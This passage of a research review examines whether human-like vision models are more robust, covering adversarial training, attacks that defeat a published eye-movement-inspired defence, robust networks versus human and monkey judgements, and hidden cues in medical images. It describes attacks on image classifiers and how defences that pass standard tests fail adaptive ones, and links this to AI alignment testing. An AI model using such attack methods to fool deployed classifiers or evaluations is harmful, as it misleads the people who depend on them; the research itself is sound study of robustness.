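The mathematical argument probably does not explain why the least human-like networks did well. It applies only if they disagree with people more often than they would by chance, but even the least human-like network in the AligNet experiments matched 34.8% of people's answers in THINGS, slightly above chance. The type of network may be a better explanation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that all the networks with a design called BEiT had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, while nearly all MobileNets, small networks built for phones, had low to medium alignment and learned poorly. BEiT networks could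 have learned well for reasons unrelated to their low alignment.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The claim that it is not necessary is well supported, since some networks did well without it. The CLIP experiments are evidence against the claim that it is often sufficient. The damaging fit and the improved one matched people's judgements almost equally often, yet only the damaging one made CLIP worse at learning from five examples. This suggests that a network can match people's broad judgements and still lose the details it needs to learn a new category.

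The U shape suggests that making a network slightly more human-like may not help and could do harm. But the study compared different networks instead of changing one, so it does not show that a given network would get worse as it became more human-like. AligNet did change individual networks, and most improved, though it moved them a long way towards human judgements in one go. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that alignment on photographs of everyday objects predicted less about learning to recognize handwritten digits. They expect human similarity judgements to be a poor guide in fields such as protein folding, where people have no useful intuitions to copy.

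### Whether the students use different cues

Muttenthaler and colleagues report that, before AligNet training, ViT-B represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which they attribute to shared texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. This change does not show that the network stopped relying on texture and background, because the odd-one-out task rewards the right grouping whichever cue leads to it. The network could still recognize a lizard by the texture of its scales, or by the leaves around it, and then place it among the animals.

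The teacher's design makes a change of cues less likely. Its extra layer can only mix numbers that SigLIP has already computed, so human answers affected how much each existing feature counted towards similarity, without adding new ones. The students could have changed more, since all their weights were adjustable. In ViT-B, however, the rearrangement grew from the early layers, which are closest to the image, to the final ones.

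The paper reports no test of how much a student's answers change when the background or texture is removed or altered. The nearest evidence compares ViT-B trained on AligNet with ViT-B trained with the unfitted teacher. The researchers selected 200 pairs of same-category pictures on which the two networks disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was while ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the AligNet network and at −0.12 with those in the other network, which seemed to separate pictures by colour or style.

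This suggests that human data made the network rely less on colour and style when comparing pictures, at least in these extreme cases. But the researchers did not alter those properties, and comparing pictures is a different task from labelling them. A network could treat a colour photograph and a black-and-white one as similar because both show a red panda, and still identify the red panda by its fur.

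A direct test would apply the method of Burgert and colleagues, which suppresses shape, texture and colour one at a time, to the same network before and after training on AligNet. Their results suggest that networks can also come to rely on cues much as people do without training on similarity judgements. Of the models they tested, CLIP came closest to people across all the suppressed cues. Yet the CLIP networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues studied matched only 47% to 53% of people's odd-one-out answers before any fitting.

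## Whether human-like models resist attack and attack-resistant models are human-like

Making a network more human-like sometimes makes it harder to fool, as Feng and colleagues found when they trained networks on human importance maps. But Shao and colleagues found the opposite when they trained networks on the band of detail people use. That band turned out to be no more necessary for robustness than coarse detail. If there were a general link, developers could use human-like training as a defence and take resistance to attack as a sign that a network sees roughly as people do.

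### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial perturbations. It replaces the ordinary loss on each picture with the loss on the worst permitted alteration of that picture:

min over θ of the average, over all training pictures, of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where every value in δ lies between −ε and ε

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The number ε limits how much any pixel value may change. For each picture, a program first looks for the permitted change that increases the network's error most. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

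Suppose the loss on a photograph of a cup is 0.1, but some invisible change to the photograph would raise it to 2.3. Ordinary training reduces only the loss of 0.1, so it barely changes the network. Adversarial training reduces the loss of 2.3, then computes a new perturbation against the updated network and repeats.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so both training and testing rely on a search. Researchers commonly test networks with AutoAttack, a suite of four automated attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the resulting score is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a better search may find perturbations that the suite missed. One undefended network they tested classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none under attack.

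### A survey of 144 models

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop paper from October 2025, Hoak, Li and McDaniel looked for a general link between human-likeness and robustness. They used 144 models and 105 measures from Brain-Score, a library that rates vision models on many tests. Some measures compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings, mostly from monkeys. Others compare its answers with people's, and a third group measures accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures. They averaged each model's scores within each group and compared these averages with its accuracy under AutoAttack.

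The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy under attack that each average accounted for. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to a quarter of a step, half a step or one step on a scale of 255:

| Average score | Quarter step | Half step | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to people's answers | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
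| Accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's robustness from how human-like it is on average. For the one-step attack, none of the three relationships was statistically significant, and even that attack is weak, since tests on ImageNet usually allow four steps. Hoak and colleagues chose small changes so that the models' scores would spread out instead of all falling to zero.

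Some individual measures were more closely linked to robustness. Under the one-step attack, the brain measure with the closest link was similarity to recordings from V2, an early visual area, made while subjects viewed natural textures. The accuracy measures with the closest links were how often a model names the shape in cue-conflict pictures and how strongly it prefers shape over texture. Under the weakest attack, robust models also tended to resemble people on tests with distorted silhouettes, where people lose more accuracy than most networks do. Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust models rely more on shape and process texture more as people do.

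They call these correlations strong, but the correlations are strong only compared with the averages. The scale on their correlation chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation. The chart contains 315 correlations (105 measures at three attack strengths), of which about 16 would pass the usual test of significance by chance.

Such a survey also cannot show that any of these properties makes a model robust. The sample includes some models trained adversarially and others trained to prefer shape. Doshi and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly raises the cue-conflict score, so it would produce a correlation between shape preference and robustness even if shape preference did nothing to stop an attack. When Hoak and colleagues arranged all the models by their scores, the robust ones formed a tight group, which they read as evidence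 that a certain kind of human-likeness leads to robustness. Adversarial training could also explain the group, because models trained in the same way might well end up with similar scores.

Training a network to be more brain-like can have the opposite effect on robustness from what correlations suggest. Measures of similarity to fMRI recordings tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness, yet training networks to reproduce fMRI responses made them more robust in the earlier brain-matching experiments.

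### A defence inspired by eye movements

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a property inspired by human vision into a network and then attacked the network. People see many versions of the same object, because their eyes constantly make tiny movements and anything away from the centre of vision is blurred and less colourful. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that having to recognize an object across all these versions helps make human vision robust.

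They therefore gave their network several copies of each picture at once. For a picture 32 pixels wide, the copies were 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, each with some random noise, a slight shift and small changes in contrast and colour. They also combined predictions from several layers, because a perturbation that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves earlier layers' predictions at "dog". The combination rule limits the influence of any single overconfident layer.

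Without adversarial training, the network reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. These scores were comparable to or better than those of the best adversarially trained networks. When a program altered a picture to raise the network's score for a category, the changes looked like recognizable features of that category rather than noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesized more generally that a model is robust if the changes that fool it typically make sense to people.

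Later the same year, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the publicly available version with attacks adapted to it:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | 11% | 14% |

The defence made harmful perturbations harder for the standard suite to find, but most of them still existed. Some robustness remained, since an undefended network can score zero. Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan had trained larger versions that were not public, but neither fact is likely to explain a 51-point drop on CIFAR-10. The first version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. Fort found it, and the figures given here are the corrected ones.

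The result counts against the hypothesis as well as the defence. This network had perturbations that make sense to people, as many robust networks do, but it was not very robust. Zhang and colleagues warn that arguments from human vision can be a source of ideas for a defence but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". They add that, apart from adversarial training, earlier defences that relied only on such tests have all failed under stronger attacks.

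### Robust vision as a small alignment problem

Fort argues that aligning AI systems with human values resembles teaching a machine to classify images, because in both cases people must convey something they can't fully state and can check only a tiny share of the situations the system may meet. People can recognize a cat, for example, but can't write down the rule they use, so they convey it through labelled examples. The machine then agrees with them on nearly every picture they check. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan stress that agreement in most cases doesn't guarantee agreement in all of them, and an attacker can search for the exceptions. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial perturbations a "warmup problem" for alignment and warn that the larger problem may be even harder.

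The comparison between robust vision and alignment is a good warning about testing, since the multi-scale defence passed the standard test but failed one designed for it. The comparison gives weaker support to the claim that solving robust vision would help much with alignment. People disagree about values far more often than about whether a photograph shows a cat. A solution for pictures might also depend on facts about vision, such as how an object looks when blurred, that have no equivalent in a system that writes or plans.

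### Evidence that robust networks share people's cues

If adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns people cannot see, the network may have to use cues that people can see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) tested this by checking whether image changes that fool a robust network also fool people. They computed the changes using an ordinary ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

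The researchers measured the size of a perturbation with the same formula as Linsley and colleagues. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of up to 30 do not stop people from recognizing an object. Perturbations of size 30 from the ordinary network also hardly affected people, but those from a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, such as a frog in an image of a dog, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

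The robust network is therefore sensitive to some of the same changes as people, although it took about twice as large a change to disrupt people as much as the network. The result also complicates the argument that a model's answer should never change after a small alteration to an image. If the alteration makes people see a frog, "frog" is arguably the right answer, and a network that still answered "dog" would be wrong by human standards.

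*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) examined what networks ignore. A program altered random noise until the noise produced almost the same activity at one stage of a network as a photograph did. The later stages then also responded almost identically to the photograph and the altered image, called a model metamer. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognize the same object in both.

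Metamers from the last stages of ordinary networks mostly looked like noise, and people did little better than chance at naming the object. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in every network tested, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Training on repainted photographs, which strengthens a network's preference for shape, did not help either. People still had trouble recognizing many metamers from the last stages of adversarially trained networks.

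A network's robustness was a poor guide to how recognizable its metamers were. The two had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 vision models, but this came mostly from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two variants of AlexNet, an older network, were equally robust, but the one that smoothed its signals before shrinking them had much more recognizable metamers than the one that imitated the brain's first visual area. Something about adversarial training besides robustness seems to make networks more human-like.

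### Images on which robust networks disagree

Gaziv and colleagues changed images along a robust network's gradient and checked whether people's judgments changed with the network's. A harder test is to look for images that robust networks misclassify with high confidence. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four leading robust networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers. The best, Swin-L, correctly classified 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

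The researchers took two networks at a time and assigned each a different category, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A program then searched for an image that each network would confidently place in its assigned category, by minimizing this loss:

loss = −log(first network's probability for "lion") − log(second network's probability for "race car")

If both networks assign "race car" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.21. If the second network assigns it only 0.1, the loss is about 2.41. The program adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, rather than the pixels themselves, so the results contained object-like forms. In earlier work, searching pixel by pixel for images that two robust networks classified differently had often produced images that people could not recognize.

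With eight categories, six pairs of networks and three images for each combination, the researchers obtained 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two assigned categories for each image they saw, with no time limit, and ten people judged each image. The table shows how often each kind of prediction matched a person's answer:

| Prediction | Match with a person's answer |
|---|---|
| Networks the image was designed to split | 48.6% to 51.3% |
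| The other two of the four networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Majority of the other nine viewers | 85.0% to 86.8% |

Ambiguity in the images doesn't fully explain why the networks disagreed with people. When people said they were certain, their answers matched the majority answer among other viewers about 93% of the time, but the targeted networks agreed with them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

The chance-level result is partly a product of the experiment's design. For every image, two networks give opposite answers and people choose between those answers, so each person agrees with exactly one network. The average for the four networks therefore had to be 50%. Reznik and colleagues note that a single network could still have done well. In a simulation where one network matched people's judgements, it scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The experiment thus shows that none of the four was much closer to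 people than the others, but four networks that all resembled people fairly well could have produced the same average.

Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to create the images, give a better measure of the gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks reached about 35% of the possible agreement above chance and people reached 63%. Networks that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people more often, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

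This comparison has the same selection problem as the minimal-image experiments. The researchers searched for images on which robust networks disagree, and the 17 networks they compared were also robust. Nobody searched for images on which people disagree, which would be much harder because researchers can't compute how a particular person will respond to each change. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. The experiment also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the robust ones more like people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work that did compare the two kinds. When an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed about a small picture, people tended to agree with the robust one.

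### Why both results can hold

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small region around each training photograph. The radius of that region, ε, was 4/255 for the four networks in this experiment. A vast range of possible images lies between the photographs of one category and those of another, and the training does not determine where in that range the answer should change.

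Suppose the images between a photograph of a cup and one of a bowl lie along a line from 0 to 100. Adversarial training teaches two networks to answer "cup" from 0 to 2 and "bowl" from 98 to 100. People switch from "cup" to "bowl" at 50, network A at 30 and network B at 70. Both networks classify the photographs correctly and resist every permitted perturbation. Moving an image far enough towards the bowl changes the answer of both people and networks, which is roughly what Gaziv and colleagues found. But a search for images on which the networks disagree will return only those between 30 and 70. Network A is wrong from 30 to 50 and network B from 50 to 70, so each agrees with people on half of these images.

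Gaziv and colleagues' most effective perturbations were up to ten times larger than those the guiding network had learned to resist, yet they still made sense to people. Adversarial training evidently teaches a network something about which changes matter, even when they are larger than those used in training, but not enough to make its category boundaries match people's.

Salvatore and colleagues give a sense of how much lies outside that region. They collected images that a network gave a particular label with more than 90% confidence, then estimated in how many independent ways those images varied. On CIFAR-10, where a picture consists of 3,072 numbers, the images an ordinary network labeled "cat" varied in about 3,060 ways, compared with about 20 for real photographs of cats. Many of the images labeled "cat" look like noise to people. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer ways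 when the network was more robust, but even for the most robust network the number was far higher than for photographs.

That comparison exaggerates the difference between networks and people. The network's images came from a search that started with random noise, while the figure for people describes a collection of photographs. People would recognize cats in drawings, and in photographs covered with any pattern of faint speckle, so the images they call "cat" vary in far more than 20 ways. Still, a network that labels noise as a cat with high confidence has learned a category that people would not recognize.

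Reznik and colleagues suggest training models to learn what images of each category look like, instead of only how to tell categories apart. This would give a network some guidance about images very unlike its training photographs. On small pictures, classifiers trained this way predicted people's judgements better than ordinary ones did. But nobody has shown that they place the boundaries between ImageNet categories where people do.

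### Monkeys and backgrounds

Generated images are an unusual test, so it helps to compare robust networks with biological vision on more natural pictures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) used recordings from two macaque monkeys that viewed 3,200 pictures of objects placed in natural scenes. The recordings came from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two later areas of the visual pathway.

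For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, the researchers found the pattern in a monkey's brain activity that best separated them, and used it to score how boat-like or car-like each picture was to that monkey. They did the same with the internal activity of each network and correlated the scores within each category. A high correlation means that two systems score the same boats as typical and the same boats as easy to mistake for cars, even if both classify nearly every picture correctly.

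| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

In Qian and colleagues' study, adversarial training made networks more like each other but no closer to the monkeys. This conflicts with earlier reports, cited by Gaziv and colleagues, that adversarially trained networks match activity in the primate visual system better than ordinary ones. The measures differ, since Qian and colleagues considered only the activity that helps to separate two categories. They also recorded only about 100 neurons from each of two monkeys, and they caution against applying the result to people.

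Adversarial training can even strengthen a network's reliance on a cue that people would consider irrelevant. In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise either to the object in a picture or to its background and measured how much each reduced accuracy. They summarized the difference in one number:

relative sensitivity to the object = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m)

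Here m is the average of the two accuracies. If a network is right 80% of the time with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, m is 0.7 and the result is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. Zero would mean that noise in either place reduces accuracy equally, and a negative number would mean that noise in the background reduces it more.

Adversarially trained ResNets scored much lower than ordinary ones, regardless of the size of the perturbations used in training. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues replaced backgrounds with plain grey, so better tolerance of noise on the object does not fully explain the low scores. One possible reason is that adversarial training discourages a network from using fine, fragile patterns on the object, while a large area of water or sky is harder to disrupt. The study examined this effect only in ResNets,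 and other designs may behave differently.

A developer who tests only for resistance to attack could miss a network's reliance on background. An attacker limited to invisible changes cannot replace the kitchen around a cup with a lawn, so a network that recognizes cups by their kitchen surroundings may pass the test and still fail to recognize a cup outdoors.

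## Medical images and predictive patterns people cannot see

The argument for training models to rely on the same cues as people is weakest when the right answer doesn't depend on how an image looks to people. A biopsy or a woman's later health shows whether she had cancer, regardless of how her mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks to a radiologist. If mammograms contain predictive patterns that radiologists can't see, a model limited to radiologists' cues could miss cancers that another model would find.

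### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The best-known evidence that networks learn such patterns comes from ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial perturbations alter real patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to people. Many researchers had previously thought that the perturbations exploit flukes in a network's particular training pictures.

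They define a feature as any calculation that turns a picture into a number. Suppose every picture shows either a cup, with the label y = +1, or a bowl, with the label y = −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(picture) > 0

A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. If the average is 0.3 on ordinary pictures but −0.2 under attack, the feature is useful but nonrobust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind.

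To test whether nonrobust features are enough for classification, the researchers built a training set in which the visible content of an image did not predict its label. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, chose another category at random, such as "cat", and computed a small perturbation that made a trained network classify the image as a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on a collection of images altered and relabelled this way, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

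A network trained on meaningless noise would do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. These are the results for CIFAR-10 and for a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad categories:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

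The fixed rule makes the test harder. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something about cats from the perturbations. In the random version, a perturbation might also make the dog slightly cat-like in a robust way, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such leakage accounts for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule addresses this objection because the robust features would lead the network to the wrong answer.

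The experiment does not show that every perturbation works by altering a useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues mention another researcher's perturbations, which fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) defends a rival explanation, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate, so they interfere with each other.

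The patterns could still be shortcuts, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. If one camera took most of the cat pictures, a model could recognize cats in both sets by traces of that camera, and its test accuracy would not show whether it had used those traces or a real property of fur.

### The same experiment on medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the version with random labels on five medical tasks. The images were microscope slides of tissue, chest X-rays, scans of the retina, CT slices of organs and ultrasound images of the breast, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers averaged accuracy over the categories so that common diagnoses would not dominate the score.

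Networks trained only on nonrobust features scored well above chance on all five tasks. They reached 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also used adversarial training to discourage networks from relying on nonrobust features. They tested these networks on ordinary images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and other corruptions, a controlled form of distribution shift. The next table gives the results for two of the tasks:

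| Task | Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points, but on most tasks it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The exception was pneumonia, where adversarial training did not give the best results on corrupted images and even the network trained only on nonrobust features did well on them. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore remain predictive after a change of contrast or a little blur.

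The size of the benefit is uncertain because Mouton and colleagues did not train any network on corrupted images. Such training might have made the standard networks robust to the corruptions without losing the useful patterns. The researchers also did not test the networks on images from another hospital.

The results also don't show how much performance a model would lose if it were restricted to the cues doctors use. Adversarial training removes fragile patterns, but the remaining ones may not be those a doctor would use, and robust networks often disagree with people about unusual images. No doctors took part in the experiment, and its images were 32 pixels wide, too small for most doctors to make a diagnosis.

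### When the human cue pays

An invented example shows how to weigh a loss on familiar images against a gain under distribution shift. Suppose a cue that radiologists use gives the right answer for 90% of scans everywhere. A cue that only a machine can detect is right for 95% of scans from familiar equipment, but for only 50% of scans from a new type of scanner. If s is the share of scans from the new type, the machine-only cue has this accuracy:

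accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.50 × s = 0.95 − 0.45 × s

The machine-only cue's accuracy equals 0.90 when s, the share of scans from the new scanner, is 0.05 / 0.45, or one ninth. For example, if 100 of 900 scans come from the new scanner, the machine-only cue gives the correct answer on 760 familiar scans and 50 new ones, or 810 in total, the same number as the human cue. Restricting the model to the human cue therefore improves accuracy once more than one scan in nine comes from the new scanner.

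The same calculation works for any pair of models:

break-even share = loss on familiar images / (loss on familiar images + gain on shifted images)

For Mouton and colleagues' tissue slides, adversarial training lowers performance by 12.47 points on ordinary images and raises it by 20.89 on corrupted ones, so it improves overall performance once more than about 37% of images are corrupted. For the retinal scans, the threshold is about 24%. A hospital with well-maintained equipment might never reach either level, but a program that receives images from hundreds of clinics might.

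The break-even share assumes that all errors are equally bad, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. It also assumes that the developer must use the same cue for every scan. In the invented example, a program that recognized the new scanner could use the machine-only cue on the 800 familiar scans and the human cue on the other 100. It would be right on 850 of the 900 scans. This works only if the program can detect a shift, which is easy for a new scanner but much harder for a gradual change in the patients.

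### Sex and heart risk in photographs of the retina

Networks can find information in medical images that specialists did not know was there. For example, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients' retinas, the light-sensitive layers at the back of the eye. It then tested the networks on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients.

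The networks estimated patients' ages to within 3.26 years on average in the larger group. They identified sex with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers also trained a network to predict which patients would have a major cardiovascular event within five years. They compared it with SCORE, a standard European risk calculator:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
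| Retinal photograph | 0.70 |
| SCORE | 0.72 |
| SCORE and retinal photograph | 0.72 |

The photograph predicted risk almost as well as the calculator, but adding it to the calculator did not improve the predictions. Much of the network's success may have come from estimating age. Only 105 of the patients in this test had an event, so small differences mean little. A photograph could still be useful where a patient's records are incomplete, but age, sex, blood pressure, weight and smoking together also reached 0.72, and none of them requires a blood test.

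To find out which cues the networks used, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that produce importance maps and asked three ophthalmologists to describe what the maps highlighted. For predictions of sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71% highlighted blood vessels. The maps came from different networks than the ones that produced the reported scores, and they show only where a cue is.

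Later research suggested that the fovea, the small central area of sharpest vision, also contains cues to a person's sex. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) found that their model identified sex correctly in 85.4% of healthy eyes from another source, but in only 69.4% of eyes where disease affected the fovea.

Other researchers have identified some of the cues. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of about 0.78, using known measurements such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. These measurements therefore account for part of what networks detect, but probably not all of it.

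Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, went on to teach people the cues. They used methods for explaining networks to form hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ, then tested the hypotheses on new photographs. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference summary of the project, reports that several differences held up in these tests. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more junctions and branches, more vessel area in the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker region around the optic disc.

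Before training, 26 ophthalmologists guessed patients' sex no better than chance. After learning the new cues, they improved by an average of about 2.6 standard deviations. The cues had been visible, but nobody had known to look for them. People can therefore miss a pattern either because they cannot see it or because they have not learned to look for it. In the second case, people can learn to use the same cues as a model without the model having to stop using any.

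### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can. The researchers used patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category rather than a biological one. On chest X-rays, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients, even when the training and test images came from different hospitals. On mammograms, it was 0.81.

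The researchers tested obvious explanations for the networks' performance, but none predicted race nearly as well as the networks did. Body-mass index reached an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65.

The cue also appeared in more than one part of the X-ray and at more than one level of detail. Networks could usually identify race almost as well from a ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. When Gichoya and colleagues filtered out so much coarse detail that the radiologists among them could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, networks trained on such pictures still identified race. Training a diagnostic model to use the same places or scales as radiologists would therefore probably not remove the cue.

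Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) found in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* that a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey was enough to predict race to some extent, without any information about where those pixels were. This helps to explain why small patches were so informative. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in average brightness, but an average discards most of the information in such a count.

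The shades of grey in an X-ray depend on the machine and its settings as well as the body. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that part of the signal AI uses to recognise race comes from how staff take the X-ray. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks using heart ultrasounds predicted age and sex well at other hospitals, but predicted race less accurately and apparently through other characteristics that differ between groups.

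A network's ability to detect race does not show that a diagnostic model relies on race. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks specifically to predict race, so their conclusion that medical models "appear to make use of this capability" goes beyond their own experiments. They based it partly on earlier evidence of unequal performance, reporting that the models studied in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than other patients.

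Two later findings link this ability to diagnostic errors. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024), the models that predicted race, sex and age most accurately also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. That is only a correlation. The research on X-ray settings provides stronger evidence because it tested an intervention, correcting for the settings, which reduced the bias towards missed diagnoses.

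### Fine detail in breast images

The studies of sex and race show what networks can detect, but not whether they use different cues from doctors to make a diagnosis. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) tested this by removing fine detail from mammograms. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams and judged whether either breast contained a cancer. For each radiologist, the researchers randomly assigned each exam one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Five networks judged every exam at every level.

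The results depended on the type of abnormality. Some cancers appear as microcalcifications, tiny white specks of calcium. Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting these, so the test could not show whether they used different cues. Other cancers appear as masses or distortions in soft tissue. Blur hardly affected radiologists' judgements of these, but it made the networks less confident and less accurate. When the researchers combined the two types, people and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur, so the combined results alone would have hidden this difference.

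Seven radiologists then marked up to three suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. For soft-tissue cancers, blurring everything outside these regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the fine detail the networks used was therefore in places the radiologists did not consider suspicious.

When Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred mammograms, which lack the fine detail the original networks relied on, the new networks distinguished soft-tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. Restricting a model to the scale of detail that radiologists use therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly here, but the exams included only about 30 soft-tissue cancers, so the test could have missed a modest loss.

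*Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (Raat and Evans, 2023) provides some evidence that fine detail can contain signs of cancer before the cancer is visible. The researchers showed 34 radiologists mammograms for half a second each. Some came from women who had no visible abnormality at the time but developed cancer within three years. Removing the coarsest patterns and brightening the rest raised the AUC for these images by 0.13 and did not significantly change performance on visible cancers.

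This suggests that mammograms contain early signs of cancer that radiologists can use once a computer enhances them. The filter removed only patterns with fewer than about five cycles from the top to the bottom of the picture, so "fine detail" here includes much that Makino and colleagues would call coarse. The result also needs repeating, because only 20 of the mammograms were of this early type, and two of the four filters helped while a third, of intermediate strength, did not.

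### Real properties and artefacts

Whether a model should use a pattern that people can't see depends partly on what produces the pattern. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate had considered signal and noise but overlooked artefacts, which are patterns created by the method of recording or processing. Artefacts can be excellent predictors. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun was, although nothing in the scene looked like the flare.

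Buckner reports that while living in Germany, he had visual migraines only when cycling through a certain forest in bright sunlight, probably because the light flickered between the trees. The jagged shapes he saw perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but they were not a property of the forest.

Other patterns are real even though people cannot see them. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may look striking to another bird. A predictive pattern that people cannot see may therefore be either real or an artefact.

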